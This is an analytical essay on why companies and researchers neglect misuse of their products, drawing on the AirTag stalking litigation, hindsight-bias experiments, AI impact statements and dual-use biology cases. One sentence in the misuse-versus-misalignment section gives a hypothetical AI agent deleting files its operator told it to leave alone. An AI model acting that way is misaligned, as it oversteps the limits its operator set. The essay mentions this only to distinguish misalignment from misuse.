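# Why organisations systematically underanalyse misuse of their own products

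## What misuse analysis is and the four steps at which it fails

Misuse analysis is the part of product safety work that deals with uses the maker did not intend. Someone has to imagine the harmful uses, investigate how likely and how serious they are, and report the results to whoever decides about the product, and then someone has to act. Makers of cars, medicines, phone apps and AI systems all do some of this work. Critics have long complained that they do far less of it than of ordinary testing, in which engineers check that a product works when customers use it as expected. To explain the gap, psychologists point to the limits of what designers can imagine, economists to who pays for the harm, lawyers to rules that may leave a company worse off for having looked, and sociologists to the way warnings get weaker as they pass up a hierarchy.

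### Intended use and misuse

Any definition of misuse depends on a definition of proper use, which the maker mostly gets to write. The usual vocabulary comes from Guide 51, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish for committees that draft safety standards. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), as the guide is titled, defines intended use as use "in accordance with information provided with a product or system" or, where no information is provided, use that follows generally understood patterns. The EU AI Act has a close equivalent, "intended purpose", which *Article 3* defines as the use the provider intends. Evidence of that intent includes the instructions, the technical documentation and the provider's "promotional or sales materials and statements", so a company that advertises a use will find it hard to disclaim that use in the manual.

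Misuse is use of a product outside its intended purpose that harms the user or someone else, whether or not anyone means harm. Nobody can foresee all of it. Standards and laws therefore single out reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning misuse that a competent developer could predict from ordinary knowledge of how people behave. The formal wordings differ a little. In Guide 51 it is use "in a way not intended by the supplier" that "can result from readily predictable human behaviour". ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, has the same sentence with "manufacturer" in place of "supplier", as the Johner Institute, which advises device makers, quotes it. The AI Act covers use of a system that is "not in accordance with its intended purpose" but that "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour", or from interaction with other systems. (The Act's requirements for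 the high-risk systems in its Annex III start only on 2 December 2027, by the timeline in DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*.)

None of these wordings mentions harm. Under a literal reading of Guide 51, a person who opens a paint tin with a screwdriver is misusing the screwdriver, and harm is considered only afterwards, when an analyst estimates the risk. Guidance from ÚNMZ, the Czech standards office, is less strict, since some uses beyond the manufacturer's information do not count as misuse.

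As written, the definitions include people who mean harm. The glossary of the Serbian standards institute (ISS) defines *reasonably foreseeable misuse* in the ISO 14971 wording and notes that it "can be intentional or unintentional". But the examples and categories engineers work with could lead them to picture a misuser as someone tired or clumsy. Guide 51 illustrates predictable behaviour with the elderly, children and people with disabilities. *Design to fail* (Schaub and Badke-Schaub, 2024) discusses foreseeable human error for designers, using the examples of an operator who presses the wrong button, a user who runs a machine in extreme weather, and a technician who services it without turning it off properly. Medical device standards also have a separate category of "abnormal use", for which the Johner Institute lists sabotage, gross negligence and deliberate disregard of safety information.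 Its example is a hospital technician who switches off the alarms on a respirator.

### What people confuse with misuse

A chair that collapses under someone sitting on it has caused an accident. If the same chair tips over while someone is standing on it to change a light bulb, that is misuse, and very foreseeable. Harm from using a product exactly as intended is a third problem, as when cigarettes damage a smoker's lungs. There is no unintended use to design against, so the argument has to be about the product itself.

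With AI, misuse can also be confused with misalignment. Researchers call it misalignment when the fault lies in how the system behaves, as when an AI agent deletes files that its operator told it to leave alone. When a system writes a convincing fraudulent email for a fraudster, it is doing what its user asked, so this is misuse. The two can occur together, but making a model more obedient does nothing to stop the fraudster and may help him.

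Who does the harm, and to whom, also matters. Users who harm themselves, like the person on the chair, at least have the manual and can complain to the maker. When users harm somebody else, the victim may never have bought the product or heard of it, so a warning on the box does not help them. Outsiders can also exploit a product that belongs to another person, as when a thief breaks into an account, or a man who knows his partner's passcode turns off a protection on her phone. Guide 51 does allow for people who are not customers, since its risk procedure begins by identifying the likely users and "others affected by the product".

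### Imagine, investigate, report, act

In the rest of that procedure, the analyst identifies the intended use, assesses the foreseeable misuse, lists the hazards, estimates and evaluates the risk, and reduces it until it is tolerable. One person could do all of this for a simple product. In a company, the employee who thinks of a misuse, the one who studies it and the one who can delay a launch are usually different people. This adds a step between evaluating a risk and reducing it, because somebody has to tell the person who decides. Guide 51 does call for documenting the outcome, but documenting it doesn't ensure that the person who decides learns of it.

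The first of the four steps is imagining the misuse. A failure at this step leaves almost no trace. The risk register has no entry for the misuse, no one has tested for it, and the staff are genuinely surprised when the first victim appears.

The second step is to *investigate*. Once someone has thought of a misuse, they have to find out how easy it is, how often it would happen, who it would harm, and whether the planned protections would stop it. When this step fails, the result tends to be a single spreadsheet line rated "low" with no work to support it, or a safety setting that somebody guessed.

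A finding then has to reach someone with the authority to change, delay or cancel the product. *Reporting* fails when the memo stops two levels below that person, when it arrives after the company has announced the launch date, or when a summary leaves out the one number that would have worried the reader.

Failure at the last step, *act*, is the most open to dispute because leaving a risk alone can be the right decision. The goal in Guide 51 is tolerable risk, which depends on society's values, what the product has to do and cost, among other things. A maker of kitchen knives who knows about stabbings and keeps selling them has not obviously failed. A critic who calls inaction a failure has to show that a better option existed at a reasonable cost.

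All four failures look the same from outside, because in each case the product is on sale and people are getting hurt. Telling them apart takes internal records, which mostly become public through lawsuits, leaks and official inquiries. The distinction matters because each failure needs a different remedy. For example, a brainstorming exercise will not help a company whose staff identified the misuse years ago but whose executives chose not to act.

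### The AirTag

Apple's AirTag is a coin-sized tracker for keys, bags and other easily lost items. It went on sale on 30 April 2021 for $29. The tag sends out a Bluetooth signal, and nearby Apple devices that detect it relay the tag's location to its owner. Apple (2021) put this network at close to a billion devices. Someone who tapes a tag under another person's car can use it to find out where that person lives and works.

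Apple's staff had anticipated unwanted tracking, and the launch announcement listed several features to discourage it. An iPhone would alert its user if an unknown AirTag was travelling with them. A tag that had been away from its owner for a long time would make a sound when it moved. Anyone who found a tag could tap it with a phone to get instructions for disabling it. In the *Order Partially Denying and Partially Granting the Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024), Judge Vince Chhabria called it obvious from the beginning that the AirTag would be an "especially useful tool for stalkers". He also observed that the injuries come directly from the device performing its only function. This makes the AirTag difficult to assess with ordinary testing, since any improvement in locating a handbag also makes it easier to track the woman carrying it.

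The weak point seems to have been investigation, and the sound alert is the best illustration. On launch day Apple employees told the technology writer John Gruber that a tag would stay silent for three days after separation from its owner. According to Gruber (2021), the delay was a setting on Apple's servers, which the company could change if real-world use showed it to be too long or too short. Making it adjustable was sensible, but it also meant that Apple would learn the right value from the public. No value near three days could work for people who live with their stalker, because the tag comes home to its owner every evening. Within five weeks of the first sales, Apple cut the delay to a random point between 8 and 24 hours and promised an Android detection app, as reported in MacRumors' *Apple Enhancing AirTags Anti-Stalking Measures With Android App and Shorter Sound Intervals* (2021).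 Until the app arrived, a victim with an Android phone had only the sound to go by. This omission mattered because roughly half of the people in the later class action had Android phones, by the count of a plaintiffs' lawyer reported by Courthouse News.

Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said in May 2021 that she did not think Apple would have made these choices had it consulted "even a single expert in intimate partner abuse", a remark that Fortune (2022) repeated. Apple's own staff may have come to agree. Internal documents from the litigation, quoted in MacRumors' *Apple Faces Dozens of Lawsuits Over AirTag Stalking After Class Action Denied* (2026), include an acknowledgement that the company "should have consulted domestic abuse organizations" about its unwanted-tracking policy before shipping. The plaintiffs' lawyers chose these passages, and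 quotes without context can mislead, but it is hard to see how context would make this one favourable to the original research.

The plaintiffs' accounts, which the court had to take as true at that stage, suggest what such a consultation might have revealed. John Kirkman's estranged wife found his new home. His first alert came the next day. His daughter had already received one but did not mention it because she did not know what it meant. It took him several days to find the tag, which was duct-taped inside his rear bumper. Àine O'Neill heard a tag sounding somewhere under her car and never found it. Apple told her that it could not disable the tag unless she physically had it. She left her acting career in Los Angeles and moved back to Ireland.

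There is little public evidence about reporting. The same internal documents show that people at Apple knew the safeguards would only "deter as opposed to prevent malicious use". News articles from the time of the launch suggested that Apple executives were calling the product "stalker proof". The more modest assessment may never have reached those executives, they may have seen it and preferred the more appealing claim, or somebody may have written it later. We can't tell which from the published quotations, because they have no dates or authors.

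Apple acted mostly after the tags were in use. In *An update on AirTag and unwanted tracking* (2022), the company said that it had taken the problem seriously in the design and that misuse was rare. It announced a warning during setup that tracking people without consent is a crime in many places, and said it was working on earlier alerts, a louder tone, and a way for iPhone users to locate an unknown tag precisely. Digital Trends' *Apple rolls out another promised AirTag safety update* confirmed the louder tone and the release of the Android app, Tracker Detect. According to the plaintiffs, phone alerts originally took 72 hours and now take four to eight.

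The lawsuits cite more than 40,000 stalking reports to Apple between April 2021 and April 2024. That count does not show how rare stalking with the tags is, because some reports may be false alarms of the kind Apple described, such as a borrowed set of keys with a tag on it, and victims who never found a tag will not have reported one.

Nearly all of these measures also leave the work to the victim. Guide 51 ranks ways to reduce risk, with inherently safe design first, protective devices second and information for users last, because people may not follow information. An alert on a stranger's phone sits near the bottom of that ranking. The sound depends on a speaker that a stalker can remove, and sellers on eBay have offered tags already silenced. In October 2026 the accessory company ElevationLab briefly sold an AirTag Silencer. Mendes (2026), in *ElevationLab pulls AirTag Silencer after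 backlash over stalking concerns*, reported that the firm withdrew the product after intense criticism. In its apology, covered in AppleInsider's *Elevation Lab pulls its AirTag Silencer over stalking concerns, issues apology* (2026), the company conceded that permanently disabling the speaker could help people track victims without their knowledge. Five years after the AirTag's launch, the company had either not considered stalkers or considered them and released the product anyway.

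The litigation against Apple began with a *Class Action Complaint* (2022), in which the plaintiffs argued that the AirTag's accuracy and ease of use set it apart from earlier trackers. In March 2024 Judge Chhabria dismissed most of the claims. He let three Californians proceed on negligence (a failure to take reasonable care) and strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness. He called it "a close question" and left open whether Apple had done enough. In March 2026 he refused to certify three nationwide classes because state laws differ and the facts vary from one stalking case to another, as reported in Mealey's *Judge Declines To Certify Class Of AirTag ‘Stalking’ Victims Suing Apple* (2026). MacRumors counted more than thirty people who then sued individually.

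AirTags continue to prompt new lawsuits. A woman in Medford, Oregon, sued Apple over a tag that she alleges her former boyfriend taped under her car (Sellers, *Oregon woman sues Apple over ‘AirTag stalking claims*, 2026). She says she never received an alert (AppleInsider, *AirTag stalking victim says iPhone didn't warn her, so she's suing Apple*, 2026). A suit from late October concerns a weakness in the phone rather than the tag, because anyone with the iPhone's passcode can turn off the tracking alerts (AppleInsider, *AirTag lawsuit challenges how easily tracking alerts can be disabled*, 2026).

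## Evidence that misuse is underanalysed, and the problem of hindsight

People remember the AirTag because stalkers used it. A long list of similar cases would not show that makers generally neglect misuse, just as a long list of exploding batteries and collapsing chairs would not show that engineers ignore ordinary failure.

To show that organisations systematically neglect misuse, a researcher would have to choose products without regard to how they turned out, measure the work that went into misuse and into ordinary testing, and compare both with the harm a competent developer could have expected. The two need not receive equal effort, because some products, such as bath mats, have little potential for misuse.

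Famous failures are poor evidence of how common neglect of misuse is, because they become famous through the harm. Hastie and Viscusi's 1998 law review article *What Juries Can't Do Well* makes this point about trials. A good risk manager would look at cases with and without adequate precautions, and with and without an accident. A jury in an accident case sees only one combination, too few precautions followed by harm. Journalists mostly see the same one. They miss careless makers who got lucky, which makes neglect look rarer than it is, and careful makers whose precautions worked, which makes it look more common. It is hard to know which omission is larger.

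The other obstacle is hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an event more predictable once one knows that it happened.

### Fischhoff's experiments

The classic experiments on hindsight date from 1975, and a medical journal later reprinted them as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. Baruch Fischhoff gave students a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know. One passage described the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal, who had only about 12,000 men but knew the mountains. The students estimated the probability of four outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence saying which outcome had occurred, but each group was given a different outcome, so three of these groups were misinformed.

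Students who did not know the outcome gave a British victory a probability of 33.8%, while those who believed it had happened gave it 57.2%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across several events, and the probability rose in every one, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Knowing the outcome also changed how relevant particular facts seemed. One sentence in the passage said that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". In one class, students rated its relevance at 4.28 on a seven-point scale when they had no outcome, and at 5.78 when they thought the British had won. An investigator who reads a company's old memos after a disaster also knows the outcome, and may likewise overestimate how likely it seemed beforehand and how relevant each warning looked.

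In a second experiment, Fischhoff told students the outcome and asked them to answer as if they did not know it. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average. In a third, students who knew the outcome guessed how students who did not know it had answered, and the error was 8.7 points. The third task is the most similar to what critics do when they claim that a company should have foreseen a misuse.

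FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat the work and two failures. The successful attempt, from 2021, repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a fairly large effect. The bias is probably real, since researchers have found it in many other settings, but its size is uncertain.

Hindsight bias has limits, even when it is as large as Fischhoff found. In one of his clinical cases, the students gave an unlikely outcome a 6.3% chance without knowing what had happened and a 12.3% chance when they believed it had occurred. The estimate roughly doubled, but the outcome still seemed unlikely. A shift like this can make a critic too harsh in a borderline case, but it does not make a very unlikely event look obvious.

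### The railway accident

The bias might be stronger when there is visible damage and somebody to blame. Hastie and Viscusi tested this with 277 mock jurors and 95 judges, using the case of a railway that federal safety officials had ordered to stop running trains over a stretch of bad track. Some participants had to decide, before any accident, whether to lift the order. The others learned that the trains had kept running and that an accident had polluted a river, and had to decide whether the railway should pay punitive damages, which punish a defendant on top of compensating the victims. Among the mock jurors, 33% of the first group and 67% of the second decided against the railway. Among the judges, the figures were 15% and 25%, a difference small enough to be chance.

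Hastie and Viscusi concluded that juries are bad at managing risk. Exxon had helped pay for the research while facing a punitive award of about $5 billion over the Exxon Valdez oil spill. Lempert (1999), in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, thought it would be a mistake to dismiss the study because of its funding. He objected that the study's two groups had answered different questions on different facts.

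The people deciding afterwards had good reasons to be harsher, even without hindsight bias. They read that a car with 19,000 gallons of detergent had burst, that a trout hatchery was "devastated and may never recover", and that the railway had already lost the negligence claim. Only the people deciding beforehand read that derailments usually do little damage, and that a train of a hundred or so cars often has a single tank car of detergent. They were also acting as regulators, and may have disliked the idea of the government giving orders to a private company.

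Lempert also found that the headline figures combined participants whom Hastie had asked to answer as ordinary citizens with others he had asked to answer as jurors. Among those answering as jurors, the share against the railway rose from 37% to 59%, and the average estimate of the chance of a serious accident rose from 37% to 56%. The judges' average estimate rose almost as much, from 20% to 36%.

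The criticism of the design seems decisive, because the study cannot separate hindsight from the effect of the different facts. Lempert himself still expects jurors to have the bias, and an experiment by Kamin and Rachlinski, which Hastie and Viscusi describe, supports that expectation. In it, 24% of students would have paid for a bridge operator before a flood accident, and 57% thought afterwards that the city should have done so.

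Lempert's most useful argument is that some of what people learn from an accident is real information. After the Challenger space shuttle exploded in 1986, estimates of the risk of a cold-weather launch rose and became more accurate. An accident can also show outsiders how an organisation makes decisions, which they could not have known before. A critic may use this information to judge what the organisation should do next, but whether its staff were careless depends on what they knew or could have found out at the time.

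### What researchers do before anyone is hurt

Studies of ordinary practice avoid much of the hindsight problem because they do not start from a disaster. The clearest is *That's important, but* (Do, Pang and colleagues, 2023), which draws on interviews with 20 computer scientists at ten North American universities. All 20 thought it important to consider the unintended consequences of their research, but none did so proactively. Ten admitted that they did not spend enough time on it, and four that they spent none. They thought about consequences when a grant application, an ethics board or a conference required it, or when something went wrong.

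Several researchers relied on university ethics boards, which protect the participants in a study but do not review its effects on society. Others reasoned that research meant to do good was unlikely to do harm. One language researcher thought that anyone who wanted to produce fake news at scale would probably use a different model. That may well have been true, but if every developer reasons this way, nobody examines the model that people do use to produce fake news.

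The interviews also include a case in which a doctoral student's supervisor turned down a research idea because of its possible negative uses. No list of scandals would include this success, because the idea never became a product that could harm anyone.

A sample of twenty people is too small to establish how common any of this is. The participants were academics, whose work may be years from a product, and the questions covered all unintended consequences, of which misuse is only one kind. Company staff, who have lawyers and customers, might behave better or worse.

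A much larger body of evidence comes from NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, which in 2020 required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, good and bad. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected all 1,898 statements, which averaged 169 words. About 10% of papers in effect opted out, as the rules allowed for very theoretical work, and the rate ranged from 25% in theory to 1% in research on social aspects. Words for benefits appeared more often than words for harms. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read 300 statements closely and found some that listed only benefits. They also cite a survey of 50 researchers, most of whom had spent less than two hours on their statements. In 2021 the organisers replaced the statement with a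 checklist.

These statements come from a full year of accepted papers, and the authors wrote them before anyone knew what harm would follow. The evidence is therefore free of hindsight and isn't limited to cases that ended in disaster. But authors who want to publish have a reason to play down harms, and a short statement may be appropriate for a proof about optimisation. The statements are evidence that authors put little effort into writing about consequences, but we don't know how much they considered and left out.

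*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to comparing misuse with ordinary failure. It analysed 461,181 model cards, the documents in which developers describe the AI models they share on the website Hugging Face. Only 14% had a section on risks, and most of those sections were unfilled templates. In the sections that developers had filled in, malicious use made up 4% of the risks mentioned, against 37% for technical failures and limitations. Among 869 incidents in a public database of AI harms, malicious use accounted for 22% and technical failures for 24%.

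This is a large gap, but the data on both sides of the comparison are weak. The incidents come from news reports, and a deepfake scam is more newsworthy than a model that mislabels photographs. Many of the cards belong to small projects that copied their risk section, although the figure for malicious use was still 4% after Rao and colleagues removed the copies. They think academic researchers overlook malicious use too, which seems overstated, since it made up 17% of the risks in the academic literature.

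Researchers in fields closer to crime do mention misuse. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025), a review of security research on language technology, found that misuse was the most commonly cited harm, appearing in 37% of works, though mostly as an afterthought. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined 54 papers on AI agents built for hacking and found that 57% acknowledged the work could help attackers, while 15% reported a countermeasure. Among the papers that acknowledged the danger, 77% reported no concrete countermeasure. The weak step in this field seems to be acting on a known risk. Some researchers may have taken precautions without saying so, since 43% of the papers came without code and did not give security as the reason.

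Asking people directly also produces plenty of ideas about misuse. In *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation*, van Miltenburg (2025) surveyed the mailing list of a text generation research community. Respondents named risks including scams, impersonation and mass disinformation. One called the question ridiculous and compared it to asking about the negative effects of a hammer or a kitchen sink. Only 23 of the 400 to 500 people on the list replied, so the survey is weak evidence about the community as a whole. Together with the interviews, though, it suggests that many researchers can think of misuse when asked, but that usually nobody asks them.

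This is fairly good evidence that AI researchers and small developers give misuse little attention. The evidence is weaker for large companies, some of which publish misuse evaluations of their AI models, and for industries outside computing, where it still consists mostly of examples of failures.

### GPT-2 and the opposite error

Developers can also worry too much. The usual example is GPT-2, a text generator. When OpenAI announced it in February 2019, the company published a small version and held back the largest because it feared people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. Many researchers dismissed these fears as hype, and some complained that they could not check the claims without the model. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

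The delayed release is unlikely to be why the feared flood of fake articles did not come. In August, two young researchers from Brown University trained and published their own copy of the largest model, using what they estimated was about $50,000 of computing. Anyone could use this copy for more than two months before the official release, and the flood still did not come.

Hindsight distorts the memory of false alarms as well. Before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, people in a study Fischhoff describes estimated how likely various events were. When later asked to recall their estimates, they remembered giving lower probabilities than they had to the events that did not happen. Some people who now remember always thinking the GPT-2 warning was silly may be making the same mistake. OpenAI does seem to have overestimated how useful GPT-2 would be to fraudsters,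 but it was right about the kind of misuse, because swindlers and propagandists took up later, better text generators.

### A test for past failures

A critic who claims a company should have foreseen a misuse can avoid most of these problems by relying on evidence from before the harm.

Dated internal documents are the most direct evidence. The safeguards in Apple's launch announcement prove that its staff had imagined stalking with the AirTag, whereas the undated admission about domestic abuse organisations is weaker evidence of foresight. Documents from lawsuits, including the trials of social media companies, need a further check, because lawyers may search a million pages for one damning memo, and its relevance will look obvious after the event. It helps to know how many other risks the same staff rated as serious, and how many of those never materialised.

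Warnings from outsiders are useful evidence because outsiders usually know less than the company. If they could see the problem, a competent developer could have too. The warning has to be specific. "Criminals may abuse this" applies to almost any product, whereas a designer can fix an alert that doesn't sound for three days. Eva Galperin criticised the AirTag shortly after its launch, so her criticism cannot show that Apple ignored a warning, but it does show how quickly a specialist could spot the weakness. Warnings that proved wrong, as many people think OpenAI's did, should also be counted.

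Similar misuse of earlier products is the hardest of the three to invent afterwards. Lempert suggests that a well-established accident rate may protect jurors from hindsight, and gives the example of a vaccine that has harmed one person in 50,000 over 20 million doses. Stalkers were hiding GPS trackers in cars long before 2021, so tracking with an AirTag was clearly foreseeable. A really new product has less of this evidence. OpenAI's staff knew from decades of spam that people would want to automate deception, but they had no earlier product from which to learn whether GPT-2 was good enough to be worth using for it.

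## Why designers fail to imagine hostile use, and what dual-use biology shows

A designer with no earlier product to learn from has to imagine how a new one could be misused, and psychologists have described several habits of mind that could make this harder. Most of their evidence comes from students solving puzzles unrelated to harm. Biologists and chemists provide a useful check on this evidence, because some have written frankly about when they first realised that their own work could hurt people.

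### Fixation on the familiar use

Functional fixedness is the tendency to see an object only in terms of its usual function. The German psychologist Karl Duncker demonstrated it in experiments published in English in 1945. He asked people to mount candles on a door using tacks, small cardboard boxes and other items. The solution is to tack the boxes to the door as shelves. All seven participants who received empty boxes found it, but only three of seven did when the boxes held the candles, tacks and matches, presumably because they saw the boxes as containers. These groups were very small, but Robert Adamson got a similar result in 1952 with 57 college students. In his experiment, 86% solved the problem with empty boxes and 41% with full ones.

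Design fixation is the related tendency to stick to a design one has already seen. David Jansson and Steven Smith introduced the term in 1991. They gave engineering students problems such as designing a bicycle rack for a car, and showed some of the students a sketch of a flawed solution. Those who saw the sketch produced about as many designs as the others but copied more of its features, including the flaws. When the task was to design a spill-proof coffee cup, the sketch had a straw and a mouthpiece, and students kept drawing these features even though the instructions ruled them out.

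Jansson and Smith mostly tested senior students, but *Idea fixation in design* notes that one of their experiments used professional engineers. *Design fixation*, a set of study notes on the paper, says these were thirteen volunteers from one company's structural design department. *Fixation effects* describes early attempts to repeat the work as largely unsuccessful, and its own experiment produced clear fixation mainly under the original conditions, with mechanical engineers and the original sketch. *Fixation and creativity in concept development* reports interviews with thirteen professional designers, who thought that past failures encouraged fixation and that experience of varied solutions discouraged it. If they are right, a company whose last product caught fire may focus on fire risks and overlook most others.

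Someone who has spent two years building a device for finding keys may well see it only as that. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why Tech Companies Don’t See Their Biggest Problems Coming*, an opinion piece prompted by Facebook's troubles, imagines developers telling themselves that a social network "merely connects people". But none of these experiments asked anyone to think of a harmful use, so using them to explain why designers overlook criminal use is an extrapolation, even when the participants were professionals.

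### The curse of knowledge

People who know something find it hard to imagine not knowing it. The economists Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber called this the curse of knowledge in 1989. In their experiment, people who knew companies' actual earnings could not set that knowledge aside when predicting the forecasts of people who did not. Fischhoff's students made much the same error when they knew an outcome and guessed the answers of students who didn't.

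The best-known demonstration comes from Elizabeth Newton's 1990 dissertation at Stanford. Participants tapped the rhythms of famous songs on a table and estimated how often a listener would recognise them. The tappers could hear the tune in their heads, and they expected listeners to succeed about half the time. The listeners, who heard only knocking, named three of the 120 songs.

Pamela Hinds tested something closer to product design in 1999, when she asked people to predict how long novices would need to complete a task on a mobile phone. The most experienced users predicted less accurately than users with moderate experience. They underestimated the time, and techniques meant to correct them helped little. However, they had not designed the phone.

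This mechanism explains confused users and confused victims fairly well. An Apple engineer knows what an alert about an unknown AirTag means, but John Kirkman's daughter did not, so she never mentioned the one she received. The mechanism seems less useful for explaining hostile use, because thieves and stalkers often know things that the designer has never needed to learn.

### Testing the cases that should work

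In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 students in London that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule he had in mind. They could propose other sets of three, and he told them whether each fitted. Many guessed that the numbers had to go up by two. They tried sets like 8, 10, 12, heard that these fitted, and confidently announced the wrong rule. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Only six students got it right on their first announcement.

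Many psychologists took this as a bias towards confirming one's beliefs. Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued in 1987 that it comes from a more sensible habit, which they called the positive test strategy. People test cases where they expect the answer to be yes. How well this works depends on how much the cases they have in mind overlap with the cases that really have the property. In Wason's puzzle, every set that goes up by two is also an increasing set, so a student who tries only such sets will always hear "yes".

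Suppose a product has 1,000 possible uses, of which 10 are harmful. A tester suspects 10 uses, and 6 of those really are harmful. Checking a suspected use has a 40% chance of revealing a mistake, because 4 of the 10 are harmless. Checking one of the other 990 at random has only a 0.4% chance, because just 4 of them are harmful. Klayman and Ha defended positive testing, which here means checking the suspected uses, for rare properties because it usually corrects the tester faster. But it will never find the four harmful uses missing from the list, and those are the mistakes that matter most for safety. Random testing would rarely find them either. The tester needs a better list, which in practice often means one made by someone else.

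When product testers list the ways a product could hurt people, they tend to list malfunctions. An engineer who believes that products hurt people when they break will look for ways to break them, and every fault will seem to confirm the belief. This search will miss the harm a product can do when it works perfectly, such as a tracker used by a stalker.

Barbee Teasley, Laura Leventhal and colleagues found some evidence of this in a more realistic task, software testing, in the early 1990s. People mostly tried inputs the program was supposed to accept. More experienced testers did this less, and a more complete specification also seemed to help. Testing unexpected inputs is still very different from imagining a crime, though it is closer to that than solving a puzzle about even numbers is.

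### A drug company receives an invitation

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company in Raleigh, North Carolina, uses machine learning to look for new medicines. Some of its models predict whether a molecule will be toxic, and another program proposes new molecules while avoiding toxic ones. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, holds a conference every two years on how new science might affect the treaties that ban such weapons. It invited the company to speak at the 2021 meeting about how AI for drug discovery could be misused.

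While preparing the talk, the company's scientists set their own software to search for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Within six hours it had generated thousands, including known chemical weapons. The scientists ran the exercise entirely on a computer.

*Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, a later slide presentation by Ekins, the company's chief executive, reproduces the opening of the account he published with Fabio Urbina and two others in 2022. They wrote of the possibility of misuse, "The thought had never previously struck us." They had been vaguely aware of security concerns about pathogens and toxic chemicals, but thought these were for people who handled such things, while they worked on computers. They had spent decades trying to improve human health. Even their projects on Ebola and neurotoxins had not alarmed them, and they called themselves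 naive.

Fixation is a poor explanation for why Urbina and colleagues had not looked for a harmful use earlier. Their case resembles fixation in that toxicity had always been something to avoid, so a model of toxicity was a tool for avoiding it. But Duncker's participants were trying to find a new use for the box and failed, whereas Urbina and colleagues found the harmful use almost as soon as they looked. They had not looked earlier because they had no reason to. The computer scientists whom Do and colleagues interviewed were in a similar position, since they considered consequences mainly when a form or a committee required it. Fixation may still affect how many misuses people find once they start looking.

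King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) presented the paper as a "wake-up call" for drug discovery companies. The White House took an interest and the FBI telephoned. The authors had left out sensitive details, and the journal's editor and reviewers removed more. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) called the prospect of AI inventing chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre" and pointed out that the world already has plenty of chemical weapons. He has a point about the size of the danger, because a list of molecules is far from a weapon. Ekins himself now asks on his slides whether the work should have been done, and recommends weighing benefits and risks before starting such a project. Even so, an experienced company had never considered this kind of misuse until outsiders asked about it.

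### Mousepox and bird flu

Biologists call work like this dual-use research, meaning research done for a beneficial purpose whose results could also be used to cause serious harm. In the case they cite most often, two scientists in Canberra, Ron Jackson and Ian Ramshaw, wanted a virus that would make mice infertile, because each mouse plague cost Australia's grain industry about $75 million. They worked with mousepox, which cannot harm people but is closely related to smallpox.

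In January 1998 the researchers infected ten mice with a modified mousepox virus. The mice were of a strain that normally survives the disease, but all ten were dead by the end of the month. Cohen (2002) writes in *Designer Bugs* that the researchers immediately saw what this could mean for smallpox as a weapon. Ramshaw said "Oh, boy. What have we created here?" when they learned in November that the virus also killed vaccinated mice.

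The researchers' proposal had mentioned that the virus might kill the mice, although they thought this unlikely, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0*. A biosafety committee at their institution and a national one both reviewed the proposal. By Jackson's account, neither raised anything beyond routine containment. The committees were looking for risks from the experiment itself, and a virus that cannot infect humans must have seemed reassuring. Other scientists had published similar results with a related virus, but the people involved didn't think about smallpox until the mice died.

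Jackson and Ramshaw's assignment was to get rid of mice, but Steven Block, a Stanford biophysicist outside the project, had already been assigned to think about weapons. In 1997 he led a study of the weapons that genetic engineering might make possible, for a group of scientists who advise the US government on national security. Critics dismissed the study as futuristic. Block told Cohen that he was "enormously relieved" by the mousepox result, because people needed at least one example to take the problem seriously.

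They published in February 2001 after consulting smallpox experts, who saw no reason to suppress the result. The Australian government did not object. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* explains that this was partly because another group might otherwise do something similar without realising how dangerous it could be. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the story had reached the public a month earlier because Ramshaw mentioned the paper to *New Scientist* during an interview on a different topic.

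Scientists had already imagined the danger behind the dispute over H5N1 bird flu in 2011 and 2012. H5N1 rarely passes from person to person, and two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, wanted to know whether it could become a pandemic virus. Each produced a version that spread between mammals. In 2004, a committee of the US National Research Council had included making a pathogen more transmissible among seven types of experiment that experts should review before anyone carried them out.

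Even so, the argument started only after the papers had reached the journals. A US government advisory board reviewed the manuscripts at the government's request and, in December 2011, recommended publishing them without the details others would need to repeat the work. Flu researchers agreed to a pause in January 2012. In March the board reversed its advice after seeing revised versions, and both papers had appeared in full by June. If something failed here, it was the later work of investigating and reporting the risk while the project could still change.

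Imperiale and Casadevall (2015), in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, write that biologists "largely ignored" dual use until this dispute. They add that the debate has since shifted from biosecurity (deliberate misuse) to biosafety (accidents). So even in a field with a special term for misuse, people have found it easier to keep talking about accidents.

### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life almost always uses just one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody can build one yet, and estimates put that ability 10 to 30 years away.

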